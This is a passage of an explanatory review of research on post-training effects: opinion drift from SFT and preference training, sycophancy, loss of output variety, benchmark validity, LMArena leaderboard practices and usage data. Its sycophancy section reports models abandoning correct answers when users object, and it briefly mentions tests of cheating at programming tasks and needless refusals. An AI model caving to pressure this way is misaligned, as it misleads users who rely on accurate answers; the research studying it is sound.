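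These differences match the stances in the data. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Most of WildChat's neutral answers were closer to refusals than to balanced discussions. They came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides.

A developer who uses WildChat to teach a model conversation therefore also teaches it GPT-3.5's reticence about immigration. WildChat records what users happened to ask, and Alpaca's creators wanted to teach general instruction-following, so nobody chose either dataset for its politics. Both models started from the same base model, so the data must have caused the difference, but two datasets are too few to show that the stances alone were responsible.

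Results from Google's much larger models provide some support for this. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only SFT after pretraining. The two sets scored similarly on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating at a programming task.

The team had not expected this result and warns that it may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. The comparison also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because all the models had been through both. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing unwanted examples from the SFT data is often a surprisingly poor remedy.

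### How far preference training moves opinions

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used RLHF, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. They describe the effect on the models' opinions as "minimal to no value drift".

The table shows how training on UltraFeedback changed the probability of each kind of answer, in percentage points. Each cell lists the changes after RLHF, DPO and SimPO, in that order.

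| Topic | Supportive answers | Neutral answers | Opposing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 / +7 / +11 | −5 / −13 / −10 | +1 / +6 / 0 |
| Immigration | +11 / +2 / +18 | −10 / −12 / −17 | 0 / +10 / −1 |
| Climate action | +20 / +1 / +27 | −18 / −10 / −24 | −1 / +10 / −3 |

"Minimal" reasonably describes some of these changes, but not a 27-point rise in support for climate action, which is larger than the 15-point rise in support for immigration after SFT on Alpaca. All three methods also made the model less neutral on all three topics. Preference training did change the model's opinions, though less than SFT on WildChat did.

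The researchers think the changes were mostly small because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar opinions and differed mainly in length, tone and style. In preference training, a model learns from the difference between two answers, so if both support immigration, the pair contains little information about which stance to take.

To test this, they had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained one set of models to prefer the supporting answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat.

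| Topic and preferred stance | RLHF | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

Preference training can overturn opinions learned during SFT if the preference pairs differ enough. Bhatia and colleagues write that DPO moves a model only partway towards a stance that SFT has made unlikely. That fits their results on immigration but not on abortion, where opposition rose by 0.90 and so must have started at 0.10 or less.

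RLHF hardly moved this model. The researchers attribute this to RLHF's penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. But they also trained DPO with a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, 20 times as high as for the other two methods, and this may explain some of DPO's apparent strength. They report much larger RLHF shifts for models that began with Alpaca, but the paper gives identical figures for a Llama and a Qwen model, which is almost certainly a mistake.

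Training a model on one value can also change others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, using either DPO or SFT. They then tested each trained model on situations in which two values conflicted.

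The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activity when it applied each value worked better, with a correlation of 0.45, but developers can't yet reliably predict what else will change when they train a model to be, for example, more empathetic.

### Giving in when a user objects

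In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the saved checkpoints of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B to find out where one form of sycophancy comes from.

The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that every model in the study had answered correctly. After each answer, a simulated user objected, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or saying that a textbook showed the answer was wrong. The researchers measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 such objections. In a second version, the user also named a particular wrong answer.

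| Model | Switched after an objection | Switched when the user named a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| after reinforcement learning | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| after DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| after reinforcement learning | 5.3% | 65.7% |

DPO made Olmo 3 more than twice as likely to abandon a correct answer after a plain objection. But DPO did not create the model's sycophancy, because after SFT the model already gave in almost every time the user named a wrong answer. DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to give in to either kind of objection. The models had to reply with a single letter and could not explain or defend an answer, so the rates in ordinary conversation may be quite different.

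#### Which pairs were responsible

About half of Olmo 3 Instruct's preference pairs came from delta learning with a large and a small Qwen model, and a GPT model judged most of the others. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model again on each half separately.

The model switched 21% of the time after a plain objection when trained on only the judged pairs, and 38% of the time when trained on only the delta-learning pairs. Reversing the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, cut the rate to 0.6%. The researchers also trained Tülu 3 on new delta-learning pairs for its own prompts, and its rate after DPO was 27% instead of 7%.

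The two Qwen models differ in the same way, with the large one switching 13.6% of the time and the small one 0.6%. Olmo ended up far more likely to give in than the large model, whose answers it had learned to prefer. This makes sense if training exaggerates the difference between the two Qwen models rather than simply teaching Olmo to copy the large one.

#### How neutral answers can teach agreement

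None of this was visible in the pairs. Among the dataset's roughly 260,000 pairs, the researchers found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none of those rewarded the model for giving in. Preferred answers agreed with the user's views slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Someone reading the pairs would reasonably expect training on them to make the model less sycophantic.

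The likely explanation is that delta learning labels answers by their source. The score that best predicts the label is therefore

score(y) = log(p_strong(y) / p_weak(y))

where each p is the probability that the model in question would write answer y. DPO therefore rewards anything that makes an answer more typical of the strong model than of the weak one. In the film-club example, both reviews of Bromwell High might be honest, but they would still differ in many small choices of words and structure. Learning to favor the strong model's choices may also make Olmo resemble it in situations the pairs don't cover, such as a user's objection.

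Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 models on answers from different pairs of Qwen, Llama or OLMo 2 models. The log ratio of the two teachers' switching rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The OLMo 2 results suggest that the teachers' strength alone doesn't explain this. Strong models usually gave in more than weak ones, but the smaller OLMo 2 teacher gave in more often than the larger one. Training to prefer the smaller teacher's answers produced a switching rate of 17.9%, compared with 11.9% for the larger teacher's.

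The ratio doesn't explain everything. Two of the Llama teachers had nearly equal rates, 26% and 24%, yet training on their answers raised the switching rate from 12.5% to 22%. Something else about the stronger model's answers must have contributed. No one has yet shown step by step how ordinary answers lead a model to drop a correct one.

The rejected answers do matter, however. Training only to imitate the preferred answers raised the rate to 21%, while six methods that also learn from the rejected ones raised it to 32–45%.

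Removing the worst pairs doesn't seem to help either. The researchers removed up to 60,000 pairs, using a method designed to find the examples behind a behavior, and saw little change. But 75,000 randomly chosen delta-learning pairs were enough to produce nearly the full effect. The researchers recommend choosing preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, for example by using many models. This seems sensible, though they tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of factual question.

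### Where answers become more alike

In theory, preference training should make answers less varied. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and 55% of judges prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry formula puts their scores 0.2 apart. With β = 0.1, the best model for those scores gives the first answer 88% of the time. A model trained with SFT on demonstrations with the same 55–45 split would give each answer about as often as the contractors did.

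Early experiments matched the theory. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF made answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. That newer paper tracked variety through every stage of Olmo 3's training by sampling 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measuring how much they differed in meaning. The table shows the variety lost or gained at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

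| Model (7 billion parameters) | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused most of the loss of variety in both of Olmo 3's full training sequences, while DPO caused about a third of the loss in Instruct. DPO had little effect on variety in Think, probably because little variety remained after SFT. Preference training does narrow a model's answers, but it wasn't the main cause of the narrowing in Olmo 3.

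SFT doesn't always reduce variety. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, and it recovered a median of 40% of the variety Think had lost. Think had learned from the answers of two reasoning models, and Instruct from a wider range of sources. The researchers conclude that narrow data cause the early collapse. That fits the theory, since SFT copies whatever variety its demonstrations have, but they didn't test it by varying only the number of sources.

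Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained when the researchers counted only correct answers. On IFEval, 83% remained, so the correct answers there had also become more alike.

The loss of variety is harder to judge when there is no correct answer. Think lost 78% of its variety on questions about contested values. In story writing, both Think and Instruct lost about 63%, yet a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Think's stories became more similar in meaning even though their wording became more varied. Someone who reads only one story gets a better one and may not notice that other users get similar stories.

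### Variety and unfamiliar prompts

*RLHF Deciphered*, a 2024 survey, describes RLHF models as generalising impressively to new prompts but producing less varied answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested both effects together in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*.

The main experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with one written by a person. The table shows the model's win rates, including those for RLHF with two different algorithms, PPO and GRPO.

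| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT, then DPO on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then RLHF with PPO on Reddit | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| SFT, then RLHF with GRPO on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% |

DPO and both forms of RLHF helped with unfamiliar articles. On news, DPO did 22 points better than SFT alone and about as well as either form of RLHF. The researchers call DPO brittle because its win rate fell by 32 points between Reddit and the news, but the drop was so large mainly because DPO did so well on Reddit.

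The benefit was much smaller in another test, where the model learned from answers to engineering questions and then answered cooking questions. SFT reached a win rate of 60.1% on cooking, and adding DPO raised it only to 61.5%. The models sometimes wrote about cooking like engineers, and a judge told to penalise this lowered both scores by 3 to 4 points.

In the summarisation test, DPO brought gains but reduced variety. The average difference in meaning between summaries of the same text fell from 0.46 after SFT on Reddit to 0.24 after DPO, on a scale where 0 means identical.

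The researchers prepared the model for news more effectively by having a larger model write summaries of news articles. Imitating these summaries alone raised the win rate on news to 83.4%, while SFT followed by DPO on them reached 78.5%. But with DPO and similar methods, variety fell to between 0.07 and 0.08. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all began with "The article discusses". About 10% of the summaries followed the same template throughout, almost exactly the larger model's own rate, compared with 0.2% of human-written summaries.

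The apparent trade-off between variety and success on unfamiliar prompts isn't fixed. The model trained with GRPO, using the same model-written summaries, won 80.2% of its news comparisons and kept a variety score of 0.25. The researchers suggest that it stayed more varied because it learned from its own answers and was penalized for moving too far from its starting point. They measured variety only for summaries, where it matters less than in fiction or advice.

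### Whether users can ask for another view

A narrow range of default answers matters less if users can get other answers by asking. An assistant might normally suggest recipes with meat, for instance, but switch to vegan ones if the user says they are vegan. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training a model towards one view makes it harder to get the opposite view on request.

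One study used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. It trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one side, using SFT on all three, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. It then tested the models on new questions, first without instructions and then with an instruction to follow a stated principle.

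Before this training, the models followed either principle well. During training, they increasingly followed the trained principle by default and became worse at following the other, even on topics that the training had left out. This happened with SFT, DPO and RLHF, so it isn't specific to preference training. In both DPO and RLHF, weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model strengthened the effect.

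When Dierking and colleagues described a principle and asked which answer matched it, the models usually could no longer tell, so most of these failures didn't look like refusals. A little extra SFT on such matching questions raised the Llama models' success at both matching and following principles from near zero to over 90%, and the models largely kept their trained defaults. However, the prompts for the two tasks were similar, so some of the recovery may have come from practice with the wording.

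Real assistants rarely receive such one-sided training, so the loss is probably smaller in practice. Multiple-choice tests may also exaggerate the loss. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in open-ended answers, although they lost that ability too as training continued.

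## How well test scores predict what people prefer

Developers often use benchmarks to guess which model people will prefer, because running a test is much cheaper than paying people to compare answers. Researchers check these guesses by calculating the correlation between test scores and human ratings across several models. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one falls as the other rises.

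### Four Llama 2 models

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing*, compared 160 benchmark scores with human evaluations, but for only four models. These were the versions of Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF.

For the human ratings, the researchers used prompts about common tasks, such as making minestrone or softening a message to somebody who keeps parking in the wrong space. The prompts included 11,291 single requests and 2,081 longer conversations. Paid annotators compared each model's answers with GPT-3.5's on a seven-point scale, with at least three people judging each comparison.

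On most benchmarks, models with higher scores also received higher human ratings. HellaSwag, several MMLU subjects and a set of school science questions were among the best predictors. The second-best predictor was a test of whether a model can follow an instruction that conflicts with its usual behavior. Some tests of common sense, including COPA and SIQA, predicted the ratings poorly or not at all.

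Models with higher benchmark scores tended to get lower human ratings for safety and for their answers to prompts designed to elicit dishonest or harmful responses. The researchers suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety measures may be poor. Human ratings for help with language and for open questions had little relation to scores on most benchmarks.

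The main finding is probably right but less useful than it sounds. The four models differ mainly in size, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so nearly any two measures of quality would correlate. Developers often need to choose between models of the same size with different training, and a benchmark can be no help in that choice. For example, the models that Wang and colleagues trained on Flan V2 and ShareGPT had almost the same MMLU score but very different win rates.

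Four models are also too few to show which benchmarks best predict people's preferences. They can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a benchmark unrelated to those preferences would still match people's ranking one time in 24. Among 160 such benchmarks, about seven would match it by luck.

Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted formulas that predict a model's human ratings from all its benchmark scores. They fitted each formula to three models and tested it on the fourth, and the predictions were mostly close. But with about 150 benchmark scores and only three models, countless formulas fit equally well, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the result.

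Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, collected 776 ratings of seven voice assistants from people who had talked to an assistant for ten minutes. The ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the assistants' average scores on 40 tests. Some users complained about long-winded answers and robotic speech, which the tests don't emphasise. The researchers raised the correlation to 0.98 by choosing a small set of test questions and weighting them to fit the ratings. Some of that improvement could be luck, because they studied only seven assistants.

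### Giving some questions more weight

Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried reweighting on far more models. They started with the recorded answers of 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and kept the 4,364 with complete records. They then gave each of 21,065 questions its own weight:

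score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is the model's result on one question, and each w is that question's weight. An ordinary average gives every question the same weight. The researchers instead adjusted the weights so that the scores matched a preference ranking as closely as possible. They used the same loss that trains reward models, but compared whole models instead of single answers.

The weights were learned from smaller models and tested on larger ones. The table shows rank correlations for models with at least 70 billion parameters. Each row has a different target ranking.

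| Target ranking | All questions equal | Best single task | Reweighted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, first reward model | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness, second reward model | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty, first reward model | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty, third reward model | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The ordinary average contained very little information about the target rankings. Reweighting helped a lot in three of the four cases, so the benchmarks contained useful questions, but the average gave too much weight to the others.

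However, the target rankings came from reward models, not people. The reward models scored each language model's answers to the prompts in IFEval, the test of precise instructions. The study therefore shows that benchmark questions can predict how a reward model ranks language models, including any bias in that ranking towards length or style. The two helpfulness rows differ considerably, which suggests that the choice of reward model matters a lot.

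The method also needs a lot of data. It worked best with about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. As few as 20 models could be enough, but the researchers found the right 20 only by trying many groups. They accept that someone who already has a reliable preference ranking may not need a new benchmark.

### Two multilingual tests that missed the target

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into ratings, which many developers treat as the standard measure of what people prefer.

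Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, compared these ratings with scores on MT-AIME24, a benchmark of competition mathematics in many languages, and INCLUDE, a multilingual benchmark of multiple-choice questions about regional knowledge. They tested Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model, each in a version that reasons at length before answering and a version that doesn't.

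The rank correlation with LMArena ratings was −0.09 for MT-AIME24 and −0.26 for INCLUDE. The reasoning versions scored much higher on both benchmarks, but LMArena's voters often did not prefer them.

This is probably because the benchmarks don't really measure language skill. MT-AIME24 scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on an English mathematics test, and INCLUDE scores correlated at 0.83 with scores on an English knowledge test. The researchers also read one Qwen model's mistakes in 11 languages and found that most were errors of reasoning or fact, not misunderstandings of the question. In French, Russian and Thai, every mistake on MT-AIME24 was a reasoning error.

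Another proposed test has a model translate an English passage into another language and back again. A judge model then compares the result with the original. The share of passages that kept most of their meaning correlated at 0.94 with the LMArena ratings.

With six models, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings were identical except that two adjacent models were swapped. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders agree at least that well, so the match is unlikely to be luck. The negative correlations are much weaker evidence, because a value of −0.26 can easily occur by chance with six models. They show that these benchmarks failed to predict the ratings, but not that doing well on them makes a model less popular. The researchers also designed the translation test themselves, and it has yet to be shown to work on other models.

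### When style misleads the judges

Preferences can also be a poor guide to accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers, most of them from ShareGPT conversations. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, 71 crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

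The researchers were also impressed until they ran factual tests. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of short facts of the kind found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT answers | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Imitating ChatGPT across a broad range of conversations made the models worse at these questions, while imitating it on similar questions helped. The broad data also didn't improve scores on MMLU or a programming test. Adding more conversations raised neither the test scores nor the crowdworkers' ratings, but starting from a larger base model raised both.

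The models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model trained on the most data and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

In one example, the models had to explain how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Like ChatGPT, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but its content was completely wrong. An expert would notice this at once, while a crowdworker would have to look up each point and would have little reason to do so when both answers were confident and well organised. The researchers had already removed programming prompts because crowdworkers couldn't judge them reliably. Using GPT-4 as a rater didn't solve the problem, since its ratings followed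 the same trends as the crowdworkers'.

Natural Questions accepts only exact matches, so the fall in factual scores may be partly an effect of format, as with InstructGPT's scores on SQuAD and DROP. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect a conflict between conversational training and the tests. Imitation can also improve ability, as when training on ShareGPT improved Wang and colleagues' model on both MMLU and mathematics. Still, the crowdworkers' ratings did not reflect how much worse the imitation models were at facts than ChatGPT.

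### Competing for votes

If style can win votes, a company can train a model to write in the style that wins them. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model had a rating of 1417 on LMArena (quoted in Willison, 2025), but it released a different version to the public.

LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. AiNews reports that when LMArena rated the public version, it ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta replied that it often experiments with different variants.

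The experimental model's rating reflected voters' preference for its answers, but it misled anyone who thought it applied to the model they could download.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) then found a more general problem. LMArena had let some companies test unreleased models on the site without publishing the scores, and Meta had tested 27 of them before releasing Llama 4. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies and has models on the site. They disclosed this and said their experience of submitting models had prompted the study.

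Choosing the best of several scores overstates a model's quality even if all the models are equally good, because every rating depends partly on chance. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of this size is not unusual. But if a company submitted 27 identical copies with that margin, the best rating would on average be about 20 points too high.

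When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, the versions were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real preference among voters. If so, a company that publishes the higher-rated version has chosen a model that voters do like more, although a rival that submitted only one version had no such choice. LMArena could remove the effect of luck by calculating the published rating only from votes cast after the company chose which version to publish.

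LMArena disputed that testing several variants automatically gives an advantage. It also said, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Willison found this disappointing because it doesn't answer the main criticism, which is that a company can look at its private scores and then release whichever model did best.

Some of LMArena's other objections are stronger. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects a claim that private testing could add 100 points to a rating, because the numbers behind it didn't come from LMArena's site. They came from a simulation, and Singh and colleagues describe its result inconsistently, once as about 100 points from 10 variants and once as about 50 points from 20.

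The two sides also disagreed about how much of the site's data went to open models. LMArena put the share at 40.9% and criticised the researchers' figure of about 9%. Most of the difference comes from how each side defined "open". The researchers' figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, raises their estimate to 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

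### Right once or right every time

A high average score can hide failures that matter to a model's daily users. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 groups of four, each testing one skill with small changes, such as different names or layouts.

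Each model answered every prompt six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated how often a single try is right, and how often a model would get a whole group right on 16 tries, four for each prompt. If a model is right c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all right is

(c/6) × ((c − 1)/5) × ((c − 2)/4) × ((c − 3)/3)

The researchers multiplied this number across the four prompts in a group. Suppose a model always gets three prompts right but misses the fourth once in six tries. Its average for the group is 96%, but its chance of getting all 16 tries right is 33%.

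The table shows the five best models and, for comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, which came twelfth of 18.

| Model | One try | Four tries at the same prompt | All 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
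| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 answers in a group had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29 points behind on whole groups. A single vote would rarely reveal this difference, because someone comparing the two models once on a prompt like these would see two correct answers about nine times in ten.

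Part of the drop comes from prompts that models consistently get wrong, rather than from models giving different answers to the same prompt. GPT-6.2 Astra made nearly all its mistakes on a few prompts, which it got wrong almost every time. If its mistakes had been random, it would have gotten all 16 tries right in only about 70% of groups, far fewer than it did. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never got right. A user who sees a model succeed at one task still can't be sure that it will succeed at a nearly identical one.

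The scores also understate how reliable the models would be in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier group had failed. More than half of the prompts include a picture, and misreading the picture caused 73% of wrong answers. People answered only 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, and nobody tested whether they could get 16 in a row right.

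### Six causes and how to check for them

A score can mislead for several reasons, which call for different checks.

| Cause | What goes wrong | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mix of tasks | The test measures skills that users seldom need, as academic tests did for InstructGPT's customers | Compare the questions with a sample of real requests |
| Answer format | A right answer in unexpected words counts as wrong | Read some of the failed answers |
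| Contamination | The model has practised on the test questions or close copies | Use new questions and keep them private |
| Selection | The published score is the best of several | Publish every score, or test the chosen model again |
| Averages that hide unreliability | Rare failures barely affect the score | Repeat each question and vary its details |
| Judges who cannot check | Confident style beats accuracy | Use experts, or questions with known answers |

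Contamination is possible even on LMArena, where users write new prompts every day. Singh and colleagues examined nearly 200,000 prompts that the site had sent to Cohere's models and found that 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Companies whose models receive more prompts therefore see more of the next month's prompts in advance. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data.

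To see how much LMArena data could help, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% LMArena data. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from the site. As the share of LMArena data increased, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%, while the MMLU score stayed between 64% and 67%.

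Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to the leaderboard, but the model may simply have become better at the kinds of requests people make. Adding real conversations from WildChat to OLMo 2's training data also raised its win rate, and few people would object to that. MMLU can't settle the question, because it doesn't measure how well a model handles open-ended requests. A better test would use prompts from a different service. The model should improve little on those prompts if it has only learned the habits of LMArena's voters, but should improve on both sets if it has learned to help users.

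## What trials with users and deployed systems show

Researchers need records of real use and trials in which people have tasks to complete, because benchmarks and LMArena votes do not measure what happens after someone reads an answer and acts on it.

### What people now ask for

The largest records of use come from OpenAI. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort a sample of messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans by topic, so no person had to read them. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later.

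OpenAI now updates such figures regularly, using a million messages a month. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The shares in the first four rows below come from Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's files. The last row is the remainder. The final column lists the closest tasks in FLAN and T0.

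| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 | Closest academic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness) | 26.1% | 28.1% | Few |
| Writing (drafting, editing, translation, summaries, fiction) | 34.1% | 21.4% | Translation, summarisation |
| Technical help (programming, mathematics, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% | Few |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% | None |
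| Everything else, including seeking information and self-expression | 24.3% | 37.1% | Questions answered from memory |

Academic tasks overlap little with what people ask ChatGPT. Translation and summarisation are only part of a topic that now accounts for about a fifth of messages. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another, spotting paraphrases and labelling reviews as positive or negative have no topic of their own. But these figures may understate the demand for academic tasks, because somebody who needs ten thousand reviews labelled would probably write a program that calls a model, not type them into ChatGPT.

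The studies also classify requests differently. Wei and colleagues grouped datasets by the skill they test, and InstructGPT's contractors grouped prompts mostly by the kind of output. OpenAI's classifier uses 23 detailed labels, which OpenAI combines into seven broad topics. A request for gift ideas would have counted as brainstorming in the InstructGPT study and would probably count as practical guidance now. So we can't measure how demand has changed since 2022 by comparing the studies' percentages.

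A second classification divides messages into asking, doing and expressing. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) defines asking as seeking information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions. Doing means requesting an output, such as a redrafted email or a table of the names and dates in a text, and expressing covers messages that are neither asking nor doing. The request for a table could have come from an academic dataset, but most requests for advice could not, because they have no reference answer. OpenAI found that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as they are outside work, where asking is the largest category.

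Work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total between July 2024 and September 2026. Some of that work may have moved elsewhere. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only plans that individuals manage, and excludes Codex, the company's agent for programming and other work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use inside OpenAI. The small share of programming requests in ChatGPT is therefore poor evidence that people have stopped using models to program.

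The old and new figures aren't comparable either, because OpenAI enlarged its sample and recalculated earlier months, as Rijo explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). In the new series, 67.8% of messages in September 2026 were unrelated to work, lower than the figure Chatterji and colleagues gave for June 2025. Anyone who joined the two series would wrongly conclude that personal use had declined.

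A more basic limitation of usage logs is that they record requests but not results. If somebody asks ChatGPT about a headache and then stops typing, the log doesn't show whether the answer was excellent, useless or dangerous.

### A medical trial with members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether assistants help people decide what to do about their symptoms. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten written scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

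The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, a Cohere model that searches the web. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted sites such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares how often each model named at least one relevant condition when given the whole scenario and when talking to a participant. The last column shows how often the model chose the right course of action without a participant.

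| Model | Condition, with the whole scenario | Condition, in conversation | Course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

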